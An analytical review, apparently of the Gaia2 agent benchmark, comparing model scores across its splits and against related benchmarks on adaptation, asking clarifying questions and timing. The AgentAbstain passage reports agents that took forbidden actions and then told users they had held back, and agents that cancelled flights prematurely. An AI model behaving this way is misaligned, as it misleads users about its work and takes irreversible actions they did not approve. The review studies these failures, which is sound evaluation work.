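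Even the pass@1 scores are safer to compare with each other than with those in the 2025 table. GPT-5.4 scored 25.6 on Ambiguity, half of what the older GPT-5 (high) scored in 2025, and it also scored lower on Execution. But Caciolai and colleagues used a different scaffold and a newer judge, left out runs in which the agent barely started, and ran the proprietary models at their default reasoning effort. Any of these differences could have changed the scores, so the drop is not good evidence that OpenAI's models got worse.

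Claude Opus 4.7 has the top score on all four splits in the table, although its lead on Search is small. The 2025 claim that no model dominates therefore no longer holds for these splits. It might still hold for the whole benchmark if Opus 4.7 did badly on one of the other three splits.

We found no split scores for the strongest models of December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, though their developers may have published some that are hard to find.

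### Are Execution and Search solved?

Froger and colleagues reported that their best agent still failed 31 percent of Execution attempts and 20 percent of Search attempts. Their statement in a talk that these splits were "almost already saturated", with little room left for improvement, was therefore premature.

The newer scores support it better for Search. The runs by Caciolai and colleagues show how often an agent solved the same English scenario at least once in three attempts, and how often it did so all three times:

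| Model | Search: at least once | Search: all three times | Execution: at least once | Execution: all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.6 | 67.7 | 88.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 94.3 | 63.9 | 73.8 | 28.7 |

All three models can solve almost every Search scenario, but each fails about a third of them at least once in three attempts. Some of those failures may be correct runs that the verifier wrongly rejected, since at its published recall an agent that made no mistakes would score only about 95 percent.

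The models still differ on Execution. Kimi 2.6 matches the proprietary models on Search but solves only 29 percent of Execution scenarios three times in a row, compared with 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. This gap would matter more than the gap in pass@1 to a user who relies on an agent to make changes unsupervised.

### The gap between open-weight and proprietary models

The next table compares the best proprietary score with the best open-weight score on each split. The 2025 figures come from all sixteen entries on the leaderboard, and the 2026 figures come from the English runs by Caciolai and colleagues.

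| Split | 2025: proprietary | 2025: open | 2025: gap | 2026: proprietary | 2026: open | 2026: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2 | 43.1 | 26.1 | 79.4 | 54.8 | 24.6 |
| Search | 79.6 | 36.2 | 43.4 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 2.5 |
| Ambiguity | 51.9 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 |
| Adaptability | 42.1 | 32.5 | 9.6 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 18.7 |
| Time | 8.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 | no score | no score | unknown |
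| Noise | 35.4 | 18.8 | 16.6 | no score | no score | unknown |
| Agent2Agent | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | no score | no score | unknown |

The gap between open and closed models has changed most on Search. In 2025 it was wider there than on any other split, and Hugging Face remarked that closed models dominated search-heavy tasks. By August 2026, it had almost disappeared. The gap on Time was small in 2025 because nearly every model scored close to zero.

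On the other three splits, the 2026 gap between proprietary and open models comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.7. Without it, the best proprietary model would lead the best open one by about eight points on Execution and by less than one on Search and Ambiguity, and would trail by six on Adaptability. All three open-weight models in the August table beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on both Execution and Adaptability. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, is, like Gemini, a Google model, and is small enough to run on a single powerful machine.

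The comparison has weaknesses. The open models ran with thinking mode on while the proprietary ones ran at default effort, which may have favored the open models. Kimi 2.6 used a different scaffold from the rest because of the fault described above. The test included only three proprietary models, so removing one makes a large difference.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, provide a second comparison, between two cheaper models. They were testing a way to coordinate several agents, but they also ran each model alone in a ReAct loop. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 44.5 over four splits, and Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Flash averaged 46.9:

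| Model | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 84.4 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 37.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 |

Each score is based on only 32 scenarios, so the largest difference, on Execution, is four scenarios. This is too little data to rank the two models on any single split. The scores are consistent with the August results, in which open-weight models are close to most proprietary ones and either kind can score higher.

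The gap between open-weight and proprietary models also depends on the benchmark. In December 2025 results from Cai and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 75.2 on tau2-bench against GPT-5's 84.2, but only 24.9 against 42.1 on Gaia2. Their training raised DeepSeek V3.1 from 42.8 to 80.2 on tau2-bench but only from 21.9 to 29.5 on Gaia2. The training may have been better suited to tau2-bench's conversations with a simulated customer.

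## What does the adaptability split add to plain execution?

An Execution scenario is over once the agent has made the right changes. In an Adaptability scenario, someone responds to those changes, and the agent then has to revise its own work. Froger and colleagues had annotators build all of these scenarios in the same four steps:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as arranging to view a property with a friend called Kaida.
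2. The agent carries it out and reports to the user.
3. An event arrives that results from something the agent did. Kaida might reply that she would rather see a different property. In other scenarios, an order or a cab ride falls through.
4. The agent revises the arrangements.

The event always comes after the agent's report. Annotators have to write it in advance and assume the agent has done what it should, because Kaida can't turn down a property that the agent never wrote to her about. Tying the event to the report gives the simulation a clear moment to send it. The drawback is that the agent never has to cope with a change halfway through a series of actions.

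The agent doesn't have to discover the change either, because Gaia2's default setting notifies it of such events.

### The user says in advance what may change

The annotator guidelines require the user's request to state what the agent may do if something changes, without spelling out the exact steps. In the Kaida scenario, the user says that if Kaida suggests another property or time, the agent should switch to the listing she wants and reschedule.

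Without this rule, one agent might rebook immediately while another asked the user first. Both would be sensible, but the verifier accepts only one set of write actions. But the rule also makes the split narrower than its name suggests. It tests whether an agent can carry out an "if" instruction when the condition comes true, but not whether the agent would realize without prompting that a plan no longer works, or judge correctly whether it has permission to change it.

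To make the scenarios harder, annotators also add distractors, events that resemble the relevant one and are meant to provoke a wrong change. For example, another friend might suggest a new time for a different appointment, and an agent that rebooks in response to every message will fail. The stray messages in the Noise split, by contrast, have nothing to do with the task.

### Two calls in one calendar

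In their conference talk, Froger and colleagues gave an example with more conditions. The user asks the agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn for 9 a.m. tomorrow and one with Adelaide for 8 a.m. on Friday, and to email them the details. The user adds three instructions:

- If either of them reschedules, update the calendar.
- If the calls conflict, cancel and notify the attendees.
- If either of them cancels, email to ask about a new time.

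Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to 9 a.m. on Friday. According to the talk, the agent has to notice that this conflicts with the 8 a.m. call, delete the outdated entries and update the other apps.

This account is hard to follow. Adelaide has cancelled the 8 a.m. call, and even if she hadn't, the two calls would overlap only if hers lasted more than an hour. Read literally, the instructions seem to require the agent to move Kaitlyn's call and ask Adelaide for a new time, even though the calls don't conflict. The slide may leave out details from the full scenario. If it doesn't, a careful agent could fail by following the instructions.

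A simpler version shows the intended difficulty better. Suppose Adelaide keeps her call and Kaitlyn moves hers to 8 a.m. on Friday. Kaitlyn's email mentions only her own call, so the agent has to check the new time against the rest of the calendar to notice the problem. An agent that only copies the new time into the calendar follows the first instruction but misses the second.

### Why one score mixes two abilities

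The reply or cancellation starts a second turn. Shi and colleagues confirm that Gaia2's public scenarios include the oracle actions. In these scenarios, the software runs the verifier at the end of the first turn and sends the reply or cancellation only if the agent has passed, so an agent that makes a mistake in the original booking never sees Kaida's reply.

The Adaptability score is therefore a product:

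chance of passing the first turn × chance of adapting correctly after passing it

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes the usual 480 attempts and passes the first turn in 60 percent of them, or 288. It then adapts correctly in 65 percent of those, or 187, so its score is 187 out of 480, or 39 percent.

An agent that passes 78 percent of first turns and adapts in half of those cases scores 39 percent, the same as one that passes 41 percent of first turns and adapts in 95 percent of those cases. The first agent's developer should work on how it handles changes, while the second agent needs to get better at ordinary tasks.

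Removing the check between turns wouldn't change this, because a run has to pass every turn to succeed. Froger and colleagues run a separate test set without the check, since the software has no oracle actions for it. In that set, each report to the user triggers the next turn, whatever the agent has done. The check saves computing time on runs that have already failed, but it prevents the benchmark from measuring how agents adapt after an imperfect start. In real use, an agent may learn of its own mistake from the same reply that changes the plan.

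The success rate among runs that passed the first turn would separate the two abilities. Froger and colleagues don't report it, and nobody else appears to have published it. Anyone with the logs could calculate it by noting the turn in which each run failed. The score alone gives only a minimum for the chance of passing the first turn and the chance of succeeding afterward. Since neither chance can exceed 100 percent, neither can be lower than the score.

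Comparing agents on even this figure would need care, because they would reach the second turn in different scenarios. A weak agent might complete only the easiest first turns, and the changes that follow might be easier too. It would be fairer to replay the oracle actions for the first turn and then let every agent take over from the same point. The public scenarios already contain these actions.

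### What the scores show

Every model that Froger and colleagues tested in 2025 scored lower on Adaptability than on Execution. This is the expected result if the first turn is about as hard as an Execution scenario and some agents then fail to adapt.

We can take this assumption further and use each model's Execution score as a rough estimate of how often it passes the first turn:

| Model | Execution, standing in for the first turn | Adaptability | Implied chance of adapting |
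|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 68% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 58% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 70% |

On this estimate, Kimi K2 adapts about as well as Claude, and the 18-point gap between their scores comes entirely from the first turn. The estimate could easily be wrong, because first turns are probably shorter than Execution scenarios, which would make the true chances of adapting lower than estimated, by different amounts for different models. But the estimate does show how little we can learn about adaptation itself from the published scores.

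Models that do well on Execution tend to do well on Adaptability, but Adaptability is not just a harder version of Execution. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Kimi K2 by five points on Execution but lost to it by 6.5 points on Adaptability.

In the newer English runs by Caciolai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Adaptability score, 63.9, but models often solved a scenario in one attempt and failed it in another. GPT-5.4 solved 58.8 percent of the Adaptability scenarios at least once in three attempts, and only 21.9 percent all three times. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.6 percent at least once and 49.4 percent all three times.

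The verifier also makes Adaptability scores somewhat uncertain. Caciolai and colleagues re-examined a set of hand-labelled Gaia2 runs, including 83 from Adaptability. The verifier passed none of the 83, and the human annotators passed almost none. These runs can show that the verifier rejects bad work on this split, but not how often it accepts good work. Froger and colleagues' published recall of 0.95 therefore probably comes almost entirely from other splits.

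The verifier raises some concern because it fails agents that correct their own mistakes, and this split is about revising earlier work. It did so in some runs of a translated Adaptability scenario where the agent had to email an updated guest list.

### Agents that can't change their plan

The best evidence that Adaptability measures something beyond plain execution comes from comparing scaffolds rather than models. Feng and colleagues ran the same three models in several scaffolds, with 32 scenarios per split. Two of the scaffolds, AutoAgents and Skill-MAS, set up a team of agents before the task begins and don't change it afterwards. In POrchestra, the researchers' own system, an agent can pause at any point and ask a coordinating agent to change its goal, tools or budget. The table shows the results summed over the three models.

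| Scaffold | Execution: solved out of 96 | Adaptability: solved out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent in a ReAct loop | 39 | 28 |
| AutoAgents (fixed team) | 20 | 0 |
| Skill-MAS (fixed team) | 25 | 3 |
| POrchestra (adjustable team) | 51 | 39 |

The fixed teams solved a fair number of Execution scenarios but almost no Adaptability scenarios, although the same models adapted reasonably often in a plain ReAct loop. A system can evidently execute tasks and still be nearly unable to adapt. The scores don't show whether the teams handled the event they had to adapt to badly or finished work before it arrived.

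POrchestra's lead over the single agent is weaker evidence. It gained 12 scenarios on Execution and 11 on Adaptability, which looks more like a general improvement than a specific improvement in handling change. Feng and colleagues also had the coordinator step in at regular intervals. More frequent interventions helped on Adaptability but could lower overall success by disrupting work that was going well.

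A separate experiment measured recovery directly by removing access to a tool at random while an agent was working. POrchestra recovered in 92 percent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The experiment shows that recovery can be scored separately, although losing a tool is a different problem from receiving a new request.

### Benchmarks in which the user changes something

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in Tau2-bench, both the agent and the simulated user have tools that can change the environment. The agent therefore can't assume that the environment is still as it left it, and it may have to get the user to do part of the work. In Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios, the change usually comes from a third party, such as a friend or a cab company, and the user has already told the agent how to deal with it.

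Tau2-bench scores also mix adaptation with other skills. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) points out that the benchmark measures adaptation only implicitly, through the success or failure of the whole task.

*AgentChangeBench* has simulated users switch goals partway through a conversation and measures the agent's recovery separately. After the user announces the new goal, the benchmark counts the turns until the agent acknowledges it, until the agent first calls a relevant tool, and until the agent achieves the goal. In one example, a user asks to do something else first, and two turns later the agent is still listing transactions.

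In *AgentChangeBench*, a Gemini model recovered from only 48.6 percent of the goal changes on a new set of airline tasks. This result is much closer to the figure missing from Gaia2, because it measures only what happens after the change. It can't replace that figure, however, because the tasks are different and the user in *AgentChangeBench* announces the new goal directly. An agent in Gaia2 may have to work out from a friend's email that two appointments now clash.

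*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which has neither of Gaia2's simplifications, the advance instructions and the wait for the agent's report. Agents carry out long tasks on websites, and the user sends a new message while the agent is still working. The benchmark covers three kinds of interruption in five types of website. The agent's earlier actions have lasting effects, so an agent that has already submitted a form when the user's wishes change has to work out which of its steps still stand and which it can undo.

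## Does the ambiguity split show that an agent knows when to ask?

The user says in advance what the agent may change in an Adaptability scenario, and usually when it should ask in an Ambiguity scenario. The Ambiguity split therefore tests whether an agent notices a problem it has been told to watch for. It doesn't show whether the agent would have asked without that instruction.

Froger and colleagues use the word "ambiguity" broadly. Their scenarios contain four kinds of faulty request:

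- Missing information: the user orders a cab but doesn't give a pickup location.
- Impossible requests: the user wants to buy something that is out of stock.
- Contradictions: two parts of the request can't both be satisfied, as when someone asks for a two-hour meeting between 3 and 4 p.m.
- Several valid answers: the request has more than one reasonable reading, and acting on the wrong one may do harm.

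Caciolai and colleagues give an example of the last kind. The user tells the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the mismatch in all three runs, deleted nothing and asked. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where the grammar doesn't have to mark a noun as singular, it deleted both contacts, which is hard to undo, and failed all three runs. The agent seems to have relied on the singular noun to notice the mismatch.

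Gaia2 has a single score for all four kinds, so an agent that spots missing details but overlooks contradictions can get the same score as one with the opposite weakness.

### The yoga request

In the standard example, the user asks the agent to schedule an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. every day from October 16 to October 21, 2024, and to ask if there are conflicts. Suppose the calendar shows a dinner from 5:30 to 7:30 p.m. on October 18. Under the annotation rules, the agent should complete the unambiguous steps and then report the problem, so a successful run would probably go like this:

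1. The agent reads the calendar for all six days. If it looks only for entries that start at 6 p.m., it will miss the dinner.
2. It recognizes that the dinner and the yoga overlap.
3. It books yoga on the five free days.
4. It tells the user about the clash on October 18 and leaves that day alone.

An agent can fail because it never opens the calendar or because it sees the dinner there and books over it. The first is a failure of search and the second of judgment, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

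Step 3 is debatable. A careful assistant might ask before booking anything, because the user may prefer to move the whole series to a later hour. It would then fail if the recorded solution contains five bookings, because it would have made none. The user's request doesn't settle which approach is right, so the scenario is also ambiguous in a way the agent isn't supposed to ask about.

In the English runs by Caciolai and colleagues, all seven models scored lower on Ambiguity than on Execution, Search or Adaptability. They were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 solved 41.4 percent of the Ambiguity scenarios at least once in three attempts, but only 25.6 percent in an average attempt.

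### Does more reasoning help?

In 2025, more reasoning raised GPT-5's Ambiguity score a great deal but hardly changed Claude 4 Sonnet's. The table compares Froger and colleagues' scores on Ambiguity with those on the two splits closest to plain tool use.

| Model | Ambiguity | Execution | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 20.6 | 31.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 39.6 | 52.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 51.9 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
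| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.2 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 27.3 | 62.1 | 60.6 |

With reasoning, GPT-5's Execution and Search scores rose by more points than its Ambiguity score. Much of the gain on Ambiguity may therefore come from reading the calendar properly and making the right bookings, rather than from knowing better when to ask. Claude's gain of 3.1 points is small enough to be chance.

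The better evidence that the Ambiguity split measures something the other splits don't comes from comparing GPT-5 (low) with Claude 4 Sonnet. The two models score within about five points of each other on both Execution and Search, with each ahead on one, but GPT-5 leads by 15 points on Ambiguity, a gap that general skill with the phone can't easily explain.

### The user asks to be asked

Annotators had to write requests that clearly tell the agent to detect and report ambiguities. Froger and colleagues explain that users differ in how often and when they want an agent to check with them. Someone who double-booked an evening on purpose would be annoyed to be asked about it. As on Adaptability, the instruction also leaves only one correct course of action for the verifier to accept.

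This is a good reason for the rule, but the rule removes most of the judgment from the task. In their overview of the splits, Froger and colleagues print the yoga request without its last sentence, which is about conflicts. An agent given that version would have to decide whether an overlap matters, a decision the user has already made in the full request.

The rules are also slightly inconsistent. The guidelines require the instruction in every request, but the list of scenario types seems to let annotators leave it out when the ambiguity is obvious. Some scenarios may therefore require more initiative from the agent than others.

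Other research suggests that the instruction makes a difference. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests models on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions and reports that the models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. A model like that could do well when a user tells it to report problems and badly when nobody does.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test of what agents do when asking is optional. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work based on a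 wrong assumption.

How often an agent asks depends on its scaffold as well as its model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six faulty versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or a constraint either unclear or missing. They ran five models in four scaffolds and, as in Gaia2, nobody answered the agents' questions. Agents in one scaffold, NullClaw, asked in 26.6 percent of the runs on faulty versions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. The rate of asking varied about twice as much between scaffolds as between models. The scores from Froger and colleagues all come from one scaffold, so they may not carry over to a product built on a different one.

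AM-Bench also shows which gaps agents tend to overlook. When the instructions left out the goal, agents finished only 13.8 percent of the tasks, partly because many stopped to ask. When the instructions left out a constraint, agents finished 77.5 percent, about as many as with complete instructions, and broke the missing constraint in every one of those runs. This is a harsh standard, since an agent can't knowingly obey a constraint it hasn't been told about. But if a user forgets to mention one, the agent will probably finish the work without asking about it.

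### What does it cost to ask too much?

In Gaia2, a message to the user ends the agent's turn, which is confirmed in the documentation for MASEval, separate software that can run the benchmark. A needless question can therefore make a run fail on most splits. If an agent in the Execution example stops to ask whether the user really wants to change the contacts' ages, its turn ends before it has edited any of them, and the run fails because the number of edits is wrong. On Search, the agent's question takes the place of its answer.

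Every scenario in the Ambiguity split contains something to report, so an agent can always assume there is a problem and be right. The split has no scenarios in which the calendar is free and the agent should simply book the yoga. The instruction to report conflicts may even hint that there is one. An agent still can't pass by sending a vague question every time, because the verifier compares its message with the recorded one and checks its other actions.

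Failures caused by asking too much show up only in the other splits, where they are mixed in with all other failures. The scores can at least rule out the extreme case of an agent that asks about everything. The top scorers on Ambiguity, GPT-5 (high) in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, also led on Execution and Search, so neither can have got its Ambiguity score that way.

Other benchmarks test both errors directly. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives models a question and four possible responses: call a tool, ask for more information, say that the available tools can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs a tool. Asking is right for 1,062 of the 3,652 questions, so a model that always asked would score 29 percent.

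The larger open-weight models of the time did only slightly better, with Llama 3.1 70B reaching 46.1 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B reaching 49.2. Ross and colleagues raised a much smaller model from 49.1 to 70.0 percent by training it to prefer the right kind of response over a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, still gives When2Call a 10 percent weight in its Decision Index. The test is simpler than Gaia2's because it covers a single decision. The missing detail is a required field in the tool's description, so the model doesn't have to search a calendar to discover it.

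*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer counterpart to the yoga scenario. It contains 263 pairs of agent tasks. The agent should act in the first task of each pair. The second is identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always holds back scores zero.

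The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. Gemini was right on 90.5 percent of the tasks where it should act and 65.4 percent of those where it shouldn't, while Claude was right on 76.5 and 79.0 percent. Claude was the only model that did better on the tasks where it shouldn't act than on those where it should. On average, the models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they shouldn't, so acting when they should have stopped is the more common mistake.

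Liu and colleagues also break down their results by kind of faulty request, which Gaia2 does not do. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models got right.

| Kind of fault | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | 55.3 | 69.4 | 51.4 |
| Ambiguous action | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Conflicting constraints | 68.6 | 63.5 | 18.8 |

Each row covers only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. But GPT-5.4's trouble with conflicting constraints is too large to dismiss, and a pooled score would have hidden it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than a point apart on Gaia2's Ambiguity split, but they may be failing on different scenarios.

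In 2.6 percent of the AgentAbstain runs where the agent shouldn't have acted, it took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had held back. In another example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Gaia2 handles premature action well, since an agent fails if it deletes both American contacts and then asks which one the user meant.

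### After the question

An Ambiguity scenario ends with the agent's report. The report has to identify the right problem, but it doesn't have to help the user solve it. "There is a conflict on October 18" may score as well as a message that names the dinner and suggests three other times. Because the user never replies, the scenario also doesn't test what the agent does with an answer. A future version could test this, since Meta's platform has a mode in which an agent waits for the user's reply.

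*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps. The gaps are missing details, ambiguous requirements and contradictions. The agent can question a simulated person, who gives the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps that the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that were relevant), so it stays low if either of them is low. For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent.

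The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model and task type | All details given | Agent has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
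| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

Part of the large drop between the first two columns is arithmetic. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so even one that caught each gap 80 percent of the time would catch all the gaps in a four-gap task only 41 percent of the time. The recall figures are a fairer measure, but they are also low. The agents missed many gaps and also asked a lot of irrelevant questions, so the same agent can have both problems.

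As in the yoga scenario, the agent can find most of the gaps only by exploring its environment. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without access to the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 percent. They also trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of the type it hadn't trained on.

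*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Gaia2's setting, with 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent may have to clear up an unclear request, report that something is impossible or get approval before going ahead. A language model plays the user and can reveal only a fixed list of answers. Chen and colleagues say that UserBench (2025) restricts its user similarly but has a smaller environment and fewer kinds of interaction. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a restricted user for ordinary question answering, where the simulated user reveals only what the model explicitly asks for.

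The best agent in AppWorld-UL, based on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8 percent, and on 78.1 percent when it had all the user's answers from the start. GPT-5.5's two scores aren't quite comparable, because the lower one also required it to ask every expected question. When the simulated user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 solved only 12.8 percent.

AppWorld-UL doesn't penalize extra questions, because questions that aren't on the list may still be reasonable. Like Gaia2's Ambiguity split, it therefore can't show whether an agent asks its user too many questions. But it does expose mistakes that Gaia2 can't. Some agents noticed a problem but asked a question too vague for the user to help. Others got a clear answer but, while acting on it, forgot a requirement from the original request. When agents asked several things at once, they sometimes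 matched the answers to the wrong questions.

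## Does the time split measure a sense of time or speed of response?

The Time split measures both. An agent can take all the right actions and still fail because one came too late. To succeed, the agent has to know when to act, and its model has to generate text fast enough to act then. For the slowest models of 2025, scores on this split depended almost entirely on speed.

### Deadlines and the tolerance window

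Froger and colleagues describe four types of Time task, which annotators could also combine:

| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by the clock | Send Jo a follow-up message in two minutes if she hasn't replied | Every minute for four minutes, delete new emails |
| Triggered by an event | Buy red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6 for under $100 | For two minutes, delete any email that mentions "Black Friday" as soon as it arrives |

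Some tasks require patience more than speed. In a conference talk, Froger and colleagues gave the example of an agent that emails the user's friends about a party. The friends reply at different times, and the agent has to wait for all of them before it picks a time for the party.

Annotators had to write scenarios that an agent can solve within five minutes, which made the scenarios easier to write and run. Each scenario contains at least one action with a due time, and the agent must act between 5 seconds before that time and 25 seconds after it.

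The verifier measures the delay from the event that the timed action depends on, such as an earlier message, so slow work before that event doesn't make the action late. The verifier checks timing only for delays longer than one second, so annotators record "immediately" as a delay of two seconds. This gives the agent until 27 seconds after the event to act.

The agent gets no notice of new products in the shoe task, so it has to check the shop often enough to place the order within those 27 seconds.

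### The cab order, second by second

In the cab scenario, the agent has to order a cab if no colleague answers its messages within three minutes. It has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages.

Suppose nobody replies and two agents make the same decisions, but one runs on a model that takes 4 seconds per step and the other on a model that takes 40. The times below are measured from the last message.

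| Step | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool for waiting and asks for three minutes | 4 s | 40 s |
| Wait ends, and the agent sees that nobody has replied | 184 s | 220 s |
| Orders the cab | 188 s | 260 s |
| Result | Passes | Fails, 55 seconds too late |

The slow agent could allow for its slowness by asking for a shorter wait. If it waited 100 seconds, it would start writing the order at 140 seconds and place it at 180, exactly on time. But it would then decide to order before the three minutes were up. The scaffold delivers notifications between steps, so if a colleague replied at 160 seconds, the agent would find out only after ordering the cab.

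If the agent instead waited until 180 seconds to check for replies, it would place the order at 220 seconds, 15 seconds too late. Under these rules, a model that needs more than 25 seconds for the last step can pass only by guessing that nobody will reply.

Time tasks with several simultaneous actions are harder still. *ARE* acknowledges that some may be impossible in the standard scaffold, which allows one tool call per step. If four messages are due at the same moment, a model that takes 12 seconds per step can't send them all within the 30-second window. The one-call limit probably isn't the main obstacle, though, since allowing parallel tool calls changed Time scores by less than two points.

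### What happens when thinking takes no time?

Gaia2's default clock counts the time the model spends generating text. To separate the model's speed from its decisions, the developers also ran the Time split in instant mode, which counts each action as one second however long the model took. In this mode, both agents in the example above would order the cab at 182 seconds and pass.

| Model | Default clock | Instant mode |
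|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1 | 26.7 |

GPT-5 (high) failed all 480 attempts on the default clock. In instant mode, where response speed doesn't count, it solved about a third of the same scenarios and did better than Claude. Its zero on the default clock therefore doesn't show that it can't reason about time.

Instant mode still doesn't isolate a sense of time, because an agent that overlooks a colleague in the cab scenario fails with or without it. GPT-5 (high) failed about two-thirds of its attempts even in instant mode, and its score of 34.4 is lower than its score on any other core split. This suggests that timing adds some difficulty, but the splits may also differ in how hard their ordinary steps are. Counting the runs that failed only the timing check would be more informative.

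Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 (minimal) gained much less from instant mode. *ARE* attributes this to their speed, while Froger and colleagues say the tasks are too hard for weaker models. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that slowness wasn't the main reason these models failed. Llama 4 Maverick's 1.2 on the default clock is close to GPT-5 (high)'s 0.0, but Llama needs to get better at the tasks, while GPT-5 (high) needs to respond faster.

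The default score still matters to anyone who needs an answer in time. In one example task, the user is queuing at a shop, and the agent has to ask party guests whether they are coming, wait a minute for replies and then immediately tell the user how many glasses to buy. A correct number is useless if it arrives after the user has paid. GPT-5's score in instant mode is irrelevant to this user because it leaves out the time the model takes to think.

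Many users don't need an agent to act within seconds. A reminder set for tomorrow morning, for example, can usually arrive 40 seconds late without harm. Froger and colleagues say the split reflects the needs of products for scheduled tasks, such as calendars and reminders, but the five-minute cap favors tasks where seconds matter. GPT-5's score of zero is therefore good evidence that it was too slow for urgent errands in 2025, but only weak evidence of how well it handled scheduling in general.

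### Does more reasoning make agents worse on Time?

*ARE* claims an "inverse scaling law", under which models that excel at tasks such as execution and search systematically do worse on time-sensitive ones. In the talk, Froger and colleagues repeated that high Execution scores go with high failure rates on Time.

The paper's scores don't show this across models. Execution and Time scores are mildly positively correlated across the 14 models, at about 0.4. The two versions of Claude 4 Sonnet came second and third on Execution and took the top two places on Time. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Execution score and scored only 0.4 on Time.

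The claim does better when we compare versions of the same model that differ in how much they reason:

| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 28.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 fits the claim well, since its successes on Time fell from about 25 in 480 attempts to 11 and then to none as it reasoned more. Claude's Time score stayed about the same with thinking turned on, so it doesn't fit. Qwen's drop could easily be chance. The margins of error suggest that the Thinking version had only one run of 160 scenarios, and a model with a true success rate of 1.2 percent would succeed about twice per run on average.

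Froger and colleagues observed that the thinking versions of Claude and Qwen write more text per step but take fewer steps. This may explain Claude's result, because fewer steps leave fewer chances to fall behind, and the cab example shows that extra thinking does no harm as long as the last step still fits into the window.

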